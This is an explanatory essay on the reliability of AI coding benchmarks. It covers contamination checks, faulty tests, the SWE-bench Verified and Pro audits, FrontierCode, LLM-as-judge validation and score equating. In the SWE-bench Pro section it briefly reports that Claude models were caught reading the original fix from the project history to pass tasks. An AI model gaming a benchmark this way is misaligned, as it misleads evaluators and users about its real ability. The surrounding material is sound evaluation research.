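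Finding them shows that the model could have memorised the answers, but not how much that helped it. To estimate the effect, Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions to change the right answer while keeping the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memory should have done worse on the new versions. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better, so memorisation probably contributed little. A test of 100 questions could still miss an effect of a few points, and the new versions may have been slightly easier.

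Evaluators can also check for memorisation by taking away something the model should need. BrowseComp asks models to track down obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly with no web access and its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In some of its longer responses, it worked out the answer from general knowledge. Counting only short responses reduced the figure to 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

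People without access to the training data can test for contamination by giving a model only a small part of a task and checking whether it recalls details it wasn't shown. The results need a baseline because a capable model can guess many of these details. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks, but also up to 53% of the time on files from outside the benchmark. The difference between the two figures is better evidence of contamination than the 76% alone. *Cross-Context Verification* instead proposes having the model solve the same problem in several separate sessions. A model that reasons out a solution should vary its approach, while one that has memorized the solution should keep repeating it. This check would work poorly on simple bugs with only one obvious fix.

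### Faulty grading

Automated tests can reject correct work or accept wrong work. One check is to grade an answer known to be right. In ProgramBench, a model gets a finished program and must write code that behaves the same way. Anthropic ran the original programs through the benchmark's tests and dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90%.

That check finds unreliable tests but not narrow ones, which accept only one of several correct solutions. The original solution passes a narrow test because a programmer wrote the test with that solution in mind. To find narrow tests, evaluators need a second correct solution that works differently, and usually a person to judge whether it is correct.

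Grading conditions can also distort a benchmark's results. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, had ambiguous instructions or tight time limits. Anthropic reports that with the tasks corrected and roughly four times as long to work, Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%. The original conditions had lowered Mythos Preview's score by about 10 points and GPT-5.4's by 7, so they had distorted the comparison between the models as well as the scores.

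Faulty tasks in a benchmark matter more as models improve. Suppose the tests for 5% of the tasks reject every reasonable solution. When the best model scores 30%, those tasks account for 5 of the 70 points it is missing, and few people will notice. When it scores 90%, they account for half its failures.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Each task gives a model a description of a real bug and the project's code as it stood before anyone fixed it. The model changes the code, which must then pass two sets of automated tests. The first set failed before the original fix. The second set already passed before it, and checks that the model has not broken anything else. The model never sees the tests, which the project's programmers wrote for their own fix.

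OpenAI suspected that many of these tests were unfair. It had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each. They flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

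GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. The score could have risen because reviewers had removed broken tasks or because they had removed hard ones. To check, OpenAI compared scores on tasks that reviewers expected to take about the same time. Scores rose within those groups too, as they should if the reviewers had removed broken tasks. When it released SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

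Brand and Denain, who reviewed the new version for Epoch AI, called it one of the best public tests of AI coding agents, but said it was limited to mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects. They also rated its risk of contamination as high.

### The audit of 138 hard tasks

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

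OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks reviewed (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow. One task asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. The other 7 had assorted problems.

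All 82 tasks had passed review by three people in 2024, under a rule that removed a task if any one of them objected strongly. Such flaws are evidently hard to spot by reading a task, but they become easier to find when someone investigates why a strong model keeps failing it.

### How high a score was possible

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be:

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

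The record of 80.9% was less than 3 points below that. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any flawed tasks would have solved about 97% of the sound ones. The slow progress would then be weak evidence about the models, because they had almost run out of tasks they could pass.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly reported that at least 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed, which would be 297 tasks. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, which is still higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

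The 362 unaudited tasks may have flaws too. Since o3 passed them consistently, any such flaws would not lower the maximum score, but the tests could accept wrong solutions or the descriptions could give the answer away. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an earlier check of SWE-bench results in which 32.67% of successful solutions had the answer in the bug report or its comments. An audit of failures can find reasons to raise a model's score but not to lower it. Discrepant analysis was biased in the same way when researchers retested only the samples on which culture and the new chlamydia test disagreed.

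The figure of 83.6% also depends on every flawed task being impossible, but OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". o3 may have solved some of the 82 in some, but not all, of its 64 attempts. A model might also guess or remember the name that a narrow test requires. The real maximum was therefore probably higher.

### The contamination probes and OpenAI's decision

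OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a new setting called `edit_only` that was not in the task description. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details that model had not been given. A second model rated how much the questioned model revealed. For the worst cases, another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from only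 the task's identification number.

These examples show that all three models had trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not say how many tasks each one could recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) later provided an estimate. Human experts gave each model a task's number and a few pieces of the bug report, then asked what it remembered. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled details of the fix or its tests. The 18% figure is stronger evidence because the 65% includes tasks on which the model only named the right file or function, which a good programmer could sometimes guess from the bug report.

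A model that recalls a fix might have solved the bug without it. Memory should help most on the flawed tasks, because a model that remembers the fix knows which unmentioned name or feature the tests require. OpenAI says it found evidence that models trained on the problems were more likely to pass, but it gives no figure for the size of the effect.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and advised other developers to stop too. The Decoder pointed to a possible commercial motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified, included its own model among the contaminated ones, and published examples that others could check.

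OpenAI had no finished successor. While it built new private tests, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind in which it had found less contamination. A later revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

### Scores above the supposed maximum

Six weeks later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 10 points above the estimated maximum. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Even if these models solved all 418 other tasks, they must also have passed many of the 82 flawed ones.

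| | Score | Tasks passed | Flawed tasks it must have passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record in February 2026 | 80.9% | about 405 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 470 | about 52 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 480 | 62 |

Three explanations are plausible, and all could be partly right. The engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Stronger models may be better at predicting what a project's programmers would have called a function or which related bugs they would have fixed at the same time. The models may also have memorized the original fixes.

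Anthropic tested the last explanation. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorized, using signs such as identical comments. It then removed every task on which any model's solution looked memorized and rescored all the models on the remaining tasks. At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions and narrowed Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the full lead was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. Mythos Preview also improved on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, which were not in any training data.

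Most of the lead is therefore probably real, but the 93.9% score is not a reliable estimate of the share of such bugs that the model could fix in unfamiliar code. A model that remembers the name of a required function can write the rest of the solution in its own way, and a comparison with the original fix might miss the memorisation. Anthropic also found a pattern consistent with Claude Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

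In early 2026, SWE-bench Verified had stagnated but was not yet saturated, in the terms that Akhtar and colleagues use. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within half a point of the 80.9% record, which seemed close to the maximum, but another model soon scored 13 points higher. OpenAI went too far when it concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real programming. The benchmark still registered a large improvement, although a lead of one or two points meant little.

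By July 2026, the benchmark had hardly any room left for higher scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0%, and R&D World gives 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. With 500 tasks, a one-point gap between scores that high could be due to chance. All three models are Anthropic's, and R&D World has no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people could no longer use the benchmark to compare the two companies' newest models.

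## What a new AI evaluation must show before it takes over

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, its first choice to succeed SWE-bench Verified, after its reviewers judged about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken.

### Why OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro and then changed its mind

SWE-bench Pro's tasks are meant to be longer and more realistic than those in SWE-bench Verified, but both benchmarks take their tasks from records of past changes to software projects and grade them the same way.

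In February, OpenAI argued for SWE-bench Pro on the grounds that it was less contaminated than SWE-bench Verified. Three models had reproduced fixes from SWE-bench Verified when questioned. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But OpenAI offered no evidence that SWE-bench Pro's tests were less likely to reject correct work.

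OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. In one check, AI agents that could run the tests and read the project's code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This check found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate check, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

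Two of the four kinds of fault, overly narrow tests and requirements missing from the description, were already known from SWE-bench Verified. The third was that some descriptions misled the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example where the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two. The fourth was that some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

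Both estimates cover only the tasks that the filter flagged, so they leave out any faults in the other 445. The later revision, SWE-Bench Pro V2, changed or dropped nearly twice as many tasks as the engineers had judged broken, though some that it changed or dropped may have been usable.

Datacurve, a company that makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had published an audit of SWE-bench Pro in May. According to clawdbytes' news post *DeepSWE crowns GPT-5.5 and finds Claude Opus exploiting a benchmark loophole* (2026), Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. It put both rates below 1.2% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an obvious interest in that comparison, but OpenAI also found serious faults in SWE-bench Pro, which it had recommended and so had reason to defend.

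### How models scored 80% on a broken test

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% (587 tasks passed) in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% with 200 broken tasks and 65.9% with 249.

Weak tests explain part of the difference. OpenAI's agents judged that tests that check too little were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers judged the same of 9.4%. If a model passed all of those tasks, the maximum score would rise to about 77% by the agents' count or 75% by the engineers'. The record holder must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

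The model may have guessed some of the missing requirements from the conventions of the surrounding code. It could also have copied the programmers' own fix, which was in the complete project history that SWE-bench Pro gave models. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve caught Claude models reading the answer there. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a repaired set-up that hides the history and blocks access to GitHub, the website that hosts many of the projects, but warns that the repairs may not stop every such trick.

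Correcting the top score for grading errors also suggests that something besides ability raised it. At Datacurve's error rates, a perfect model would score only 76%, so the top score of 80.3% corrects to an impossible 106%. Either those rates are wrong for the benchmark as a whole, or different rates applied to the best model, as would happen if it copied fixes or guessed unusually well.

When only some models take a shortcut on a benchmark, their ranking can change. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June because models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. After the switch, GPT-5.5's overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73.

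### What to require of a successor

OpenAI's contamination check was a real test because SWE-bench Pro could have failed it. A successor needs to pass several such tests, since a benchmark that passes one can still have other flaws.

| Evidence | Test | The successor fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate grading | Experts regrade a random sample of passed and failed solutions without seeing the original grades | They overturn too many of either kind |
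| Repeatability | A second team runs the same models | Scores or clear differences between models change by more than chance explains |
| Room above current scores | Independent experts attempt a sample of the tasks | Their sound solutions score no higher than the best model's |
| Resistance to shortcuts | Evaluators look for ways to pass without doing the task, then block them | Scores fall once the shortcuts are blocked |
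| Construct validity | A fair umpire examines cases on which the old and new tests disagree | The umpire doesn't favour the new test |

Evaluators have to judge how many is "too many", but they should set the limit before they see the results. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, shows how close a serious candidate can come to meeting the requirements.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge a model's code, meaning accept it into the project. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also listed the criteria they would use to judge a solution and marked some as blocking. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

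Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. Another tool adapts the tests so that a valid solution need not fail for using unexpected names. If a model writes its own tests, they must fail on the unfixed code to show that they can detect the problem.

#### Grading

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified could find only errors that made scores too low. FrontierCode's task writers also check for errors that would make scores too high. While writing a task, they first try to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for other ways to cheat. Then they write a valid solution that differs from the reference solution and make sure it passes.

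Lu and colleagues say that this process gave FrontierCode an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere in the post, they apply the 81% figure to all misclassifications, not just false positives. If SWE-bench Pro accepts 8.5% of wrong solutions, an 81% lower rate would be about 1.6%.

An outside audit would need a fairly large sample to confirm such a low rate. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Finding no false passes among 60 wrong solutions would therefore rule out rates above about 5%, while ruling out rates above 1% would require about 300.

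#### Repeatability

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, covers a wider range of projects and has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the benchmark's 132 tasks three times each with its own software. It scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 42%, close to Cognition's 45.5% and 42.8%. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, it reported 28%, compared with Cognition's 19.3%. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model, since Artificial Analysis lists a release numbered 1017, but this still needs to be confirmed.

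FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, so a score of 46% has a standard error of up to 4.3 points. Artificial Analysis scored three models at 42%, 4 points behind the leader. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the error, but the benchmark is better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking the top few.

Repeating an evaluation can also show whether a repair has changed what it measures. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the models' pass rates and rankings changed little after Datacurve removed unreliable tests from its benchmark and began grading code in a clean environment.

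#### Room for higher scores

Cognition published scores for the same eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The scores ranged from 43.9% to 54.6% on version 1.1 and from 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0. The wider spread makes differences between models easier to see, and the best model still has more than half the points to gain on version 2.0.

A low top score doesn't prove that higher scores are possible, because broken tasks also keep scores down. Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the tasks for the first version to check that the instructions were clear and the grading fair. If they published their scores, readers would have some idea of the highest achievable score.

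#### Shortcuts

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private. In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's original change, so a model that had memorized that change might still fail.

Keeping tasks private makes outside audits harder, though. Datacurve could examine SWE-bench Pro's faults because the tasks were public. Cognition would need to show its tasks to auditors who agree not to publish them, or release a few once it no longer needs them. Artificial Analysis says that 60% of its main index now relies on private tests or withheld answers, so readers will increasingly have to trust results they can't fully check.

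#### Construct validity

In one FrontierCode task, the model must write a new function that prints warnings and use it wherever the program prints one. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the code failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

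One maintainer could reasonably reject that code, and another might merge it and fix it later. Whether the failure reflects an important weakness or one person's standards depends on what the benchmark is for. Cognition wants FrontierCode to measure how well a model works out what a user left unsaid. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, gives detailed instructions instead, and Cognition considers it a great test of "pure model intelligence". A benchmark with FrontierCode's aim could replace SWE-bench Pro as a measure of useful programming, but not as a measure of whether models can write code that works.

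The choice matters commercially. Cognition sells a coding model, SWE-2, which *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised as scoring 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Cognition doesn't seem to have designed FrontierCode 2.0 to favor its own model, since SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models. Still, a company that sells models should not be the only judge of whether its benchmark is valid.

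### Who can serve as umpire

For coding benchmarks, maintainers are the obvious candidates for the fair umpire that Glasziou and colleagues recommend.

#### Maintainers' decisions

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports the most direct comparison. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

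The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than when graded by automated tests.

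Maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style and others because they didn't fix the bug or broke something else. A successor with better tests could catch the incorrect solutions, but it would also have to grade code quality, as FrontierCode does, to catch poor style.

METR's study was better at finding wrong passes than wrong failures, because 265 of the 296 solutions had passed the automated tests and only 31 had failed. The failed solutions covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found wrongly rejected solutions for 1 of them (3.7%), but with so few tasks the true share could be as high as 19%. METR also told the maintainers that the solutions had passed automated tests, which may have made the maintainers more lenient. But the models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a rejected change.

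The study gives less reason to distrust the old benchmark as a record of progress, because test scores could be far too high and still rise at about the right rate. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was weakly significant and became much smaller when METR included only models that led the field when released.

Maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria could not fairly judge between it and SWE-bench Pro, because they would tend to repeat FrontierCode's errors, just as an X-ray of flowing dye would repeat an aortogram's. A fairer study would use other maintainers of the same projects and hide both benchmarks' results from them. It could concentrate on solutions that pass the ordinary tests but fail another blocking criterion. If the outside maintainers would merge most of these solutions, the extra criteria measure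 something narrower than mergeability.

#### Comparing models instead of solutions

An umpire could also settle which benchmark ranks models correctly. The eight models in Cognition's comparison form 28 pairs, and versions 1.1 and 2.0 put only four of those pairs in a different order, so the umpire could consider just those four. Three of them include SWE-2, which scored 2.4 points above Grok 4.7 on the old version and 4.7 points below it on the new one.

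Comparing even one pair of models could take a lot of work. Suppose one model produces mergeable code 5 percentage points more often than the other, and maintainers would accept exactly one of the two solutions on 40% of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 1,250 tasks with a solution from each model, or 2,500 solutions in total. METR's maintainers reviewed 296. Outside umpires are therefore more practical for checking large differences or grades on individual solutions than for deciding between closely matched models.

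#### Experts, users and trials

Experts who don't know which model produced an answer can judge work that has no automated test. OpenAI uses trained reviewers for GDPval, a benchmark whose tasks come from professionals in various fields, and says this takes considerable resources. Blind graders may still prefer polished or familiar writing. If they do, using their judgments to compare benchmarks would favour one that also relies on human impressions over one that checks facts.

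Performance in real use is closer to what buyers care about. A company could record how often its programmers keep a model's code, or how often they later have to repair it. But people choose models partly by their published scores. One company may give a highly ranked model harder work, which would count against the incumbent benchmark, while another may give it more patience, which would favour the benchmark. Data from Devin's customers would probably favour FrontierCode, since Cognition drew on its experience with Devin in deciding what to measure.

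A controlled trial avoids much of this by assigning tasks or tools to people at random. In early 2025 METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A trial comparing two benchmarks could assign programmers to models that the benchmarks rank in opposite orders, then measure how long the programmers take and how many defects they leave. The choice of tasks might still favour one benchmark, since short bug fixes would suit SWE-bench Verified and large changes to unfamiliar code would suit FrontierCode 2.0. Trials are also slow, and newer models may replace the ones being tested before a trial ends.

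Each method of judging between the old and new benchmarks has its own bias, so the best evidence would come from two methods that work differently. If outside maintainers' judgments and the results of a controlled trial both supported the same benchmark, a shared taste in code would be an unlikely explanation.

### Replacing human raters with a model

Evaluators face a similar choice when they want to replace human graders with a language model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether the replacement is justified. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled.

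The test leaves out one person at a time and asks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. On each item, the one that agrees better wins, and a tie counts as a success for both. The model beats that person if:

Model's success rate > person's success rate − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the model being cheaper than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The difference must be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

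Suppose the model agrees better on 15 of 100 items, the person agrees better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties as successes for both, the model's success rate is 80% and the person's is 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, the model clearly beats this person (*p* = 0.007). With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't (*p* = 0.2). The allowance can therefore decide the outcome, and it is largest for experts, whose judgement may matter most. Calderon and colleagues justify the larger allowance by the cost of experts' time, and suggest requiring the model to beat more of the people when the stakes are high. Reducing the allowance in those cases would also make sense.

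The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human labels. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with some method of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbot conversations, much as automated graders do in AI evaluations. Within one set, models judged the colours of skin lesions well enough to pass but struggled with their shapes. Passing on one task is therefore poor evidence that a grader can be trusted with another.

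The original test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets didn't meet the original test's requirements. Their version repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If agreement among the human labels is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40. With the model's labels included, disagreement may rise to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

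With the default prompts, models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised that to 47%, though picking the best of several results makes lucky passes more likely. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when people agree only slightly more than they would by chance, because a model then has little shared judgement to preserve.

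Both tests reward agreement with people, so neither is designed to show that a model grades better than they do. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, the ideal grader under their test always gives the majority's answer. A model that noticed an error most experts had missed would lose points for it, just as MRA appeared to give false alarms when it found dissections that the aortogram had missed. The tests can justify using a model as a cheaper substitute for human raters, but a claim that the model grades better than they do must be checked against a standard independent of those raters.

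A pass also doesn't show that the grader is equally accurate for every model it will grade, or that it will stay accurate once developers train their models to score well on it. FrontierCode uses a language model to grade code quality, so Cognition would need to repeat the comparison with human maintainers as new models appear.

### Dropping the old test without crowning a new one

All these requirements could leave a broken benchmark in place for months. If scores rose as fast as they did on SWE-bench Pro, a successor tested for six months might be nearly saturated by the time it was approved. Meanwhile, developers would keep advertising scores they knew were unreliable.

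Evaluators can drop an established benchmark before a successor is ready, as soon as they have good evidence that its scores no longer support the comparisons people make with them. To give a new benchmark that status, they need evidence about the new benchmark, which the old one's faults don't provide. In a single announcement in February, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It had good grounds to stop using Verified for close comparisons between leading models, but not to recommend Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming another benchmark and called for new ones written by experienced programmers.

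Doctors could rarely abandon the aortogram before they had a replacement, because a patient with a suspected aortic dissection needed a scan that day and a flawed one was better than none. A company that publishes a model's coding score can usually leave the score out or report several imperfect ones. But without a common test, each developer can choose whichever benchmark suits its model. Reporting the same few provisional benchmarks for every model would limit that.

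Before releasing a benchmark, its makers can quickly try known wrong solutions, hide the project history and have AI agents look for faulty tests. OpenAI says this last check has become much easier as models have improved. Any of these checks might have exposed problems in SWE-bench Pro before February. Slower checks, such as work with maintainers or trials, can continue while people use the benchmark provisionally.

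Artificial Analysis works roughly this way, but moves very fast. It made FrontierCode 2.0 one of the nine evaluations in its main index on the day of the benchmark's release. DeepSWE, which it chose in June, no longer appears in its index of coding agents. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, that index is now the plain average of FrontierCode and two other tests.

Averaging benchmarks into an index limits the damage from choosing a bad one but doesn't remove it. FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of the main index, so a 10-point error in a model's FrontierCode score would move its overall score by 1.5 points. That is more than the one-point lead Claude Opus 5.5 had over GPT-6 Astra on that index in October.

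## How to relate old scores to new ones

When a new benchmark replaces an old one, most earlier models have scores only on the old one. To compare them with later models, evaluators have to convert scores from one test to the other. If they skip this step or get it wrong, a change in the test can look like a change in ability.

### The reading scores that fell in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren in reading since 1971. In the 1986 results, the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped sharply from two years earlier. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that this was apparently the first such abnormal result in the assessment's 18-year history. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reported that 13-year-olds had improved slightly, which a general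 decline in the schools would not easily explain.

Officials delayed the results, then published them without comparing them with earlier years. They also arranged to test more pupils in 1988 to check whether the drop was real. Evaluators can settle such a question in a later year by giving two versions of a test to two randomly chosen groups at the same time. The groups should be equally able, so any difference in their average scores beyond chance comes from the versions.

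*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) also attributes part of it to changes in the order of the questions.

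Repeating old questions is not enough to keep a test the same. AI evaluators face this problem whenever they change the scaffold around a model.

The 1990 analysis recommended using new questions to measure long-term trends only after the questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments. It also offered a rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The analysis did not fully explain the 1986 results, and officials still declined to report them. Education Week (1988) quoted a complaint that an assessment does little good if people look for other explanations whenever its results are surprising.

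A school assessment can stay the same for decades because children's reading changes slowly. An AI benchmark that never changes soon becomes saturated, so evaluators have to change it and work out how the change affected scores.

### Running both tests on the same models

The most direct method is bridging: running the old and new tests on the same models under the same conditions. Because the models are the same, differences between the two sets of scores come from the tests or from chance.

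Evaluators can then convert other scores by linear equating, a method from educational testing. It uses the mean of the bridge models' scores on each test and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. An old score *x* converts as follows:

New-test equivalent = new mean + (new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (*x* − old mean)

The formula finds the new score that is as far from the new mean, in standard deviations, as the old score was from the old mean. Suppose the bridge models average 70% on the old test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% on the new one, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A model that scored 80% on the old test was one standard deviation above average, so its equivalent new score is 55%, while an old score of 60% becomes 25%.

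Ordinary regression would give a different answer. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8, regression predicts 52% for the model that scored 80%, because part of any unusually high score is probably luck. That is the better estimate for predicting one model's result. But regression pulls every old model's score towards the average, and converting 52% back to the old test gives 76% instead of 80%. With linear equating, converting a score to the new test and back returns the original score, which makes it more suitable for a history of scores.

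The formula is unreliable at the extremes. In this example, it converts an old score of 40% to −5%. It converts a perfect old score to 85%, although a model with that score may be far more capable than the old test could show.

Equating can produce a conversion between any two sets of scores, but a conversion between unrelated tests, such as a physics benchmark and a poetry benchmark, would be meaningless. Evaluators should therefore check that the two tests rank the bridge models (those scored on both) similarly, and that the conversion predicts the scores of some bridge models they left out when calculating it.

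### Linking tests through shared tasks

Sometimes no model has taken both tests, but the tests share some tasks. Evaluators can use these shared tasks, called anchor tasks, to separate differences between the models from differences between the tests.

Suppose older models average 60% on the old test and 55% on the anchors, while newer models average 50% on the new test and 75% on the anchors. The new test must be harder than the old one, because the newer models have a lower overall score despite doing 20 points better on identical tasks. If scores on the new test and the anchors are equally spread out, a model that gets 55% on the anchors should get about 30% on the new test. An old score of 60% is therefore equivalent to about 30% on the new test.

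Contamination can make this method inaccurate. The anchors are the oldest tasks in the new test, so newer models have had the most chance to train on them. If memorised answers supplied 10 of the newer models' 75 points, the old score of 60% should have converted to about 40%. The faulty conversion would make the older models look worse than they were and double the apparent progress from 10 points to 20.

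Evaluators can drop any anchor that is suspiciously easy for newer models compared with the other anchors. That won't help if contamination has made all the anchors easier by about the same amount.

The conversion is simpler when the new test is part of the old one. Version 2 of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, has 70 questions, and removing 30 of them leaves a hard subset of 40. A score of 72% on the subset is equivalent to 28.8 correct answers. If the model would also solve all 30 removed questions, its score on the full set would be 58.8 out of 70, or 84%.

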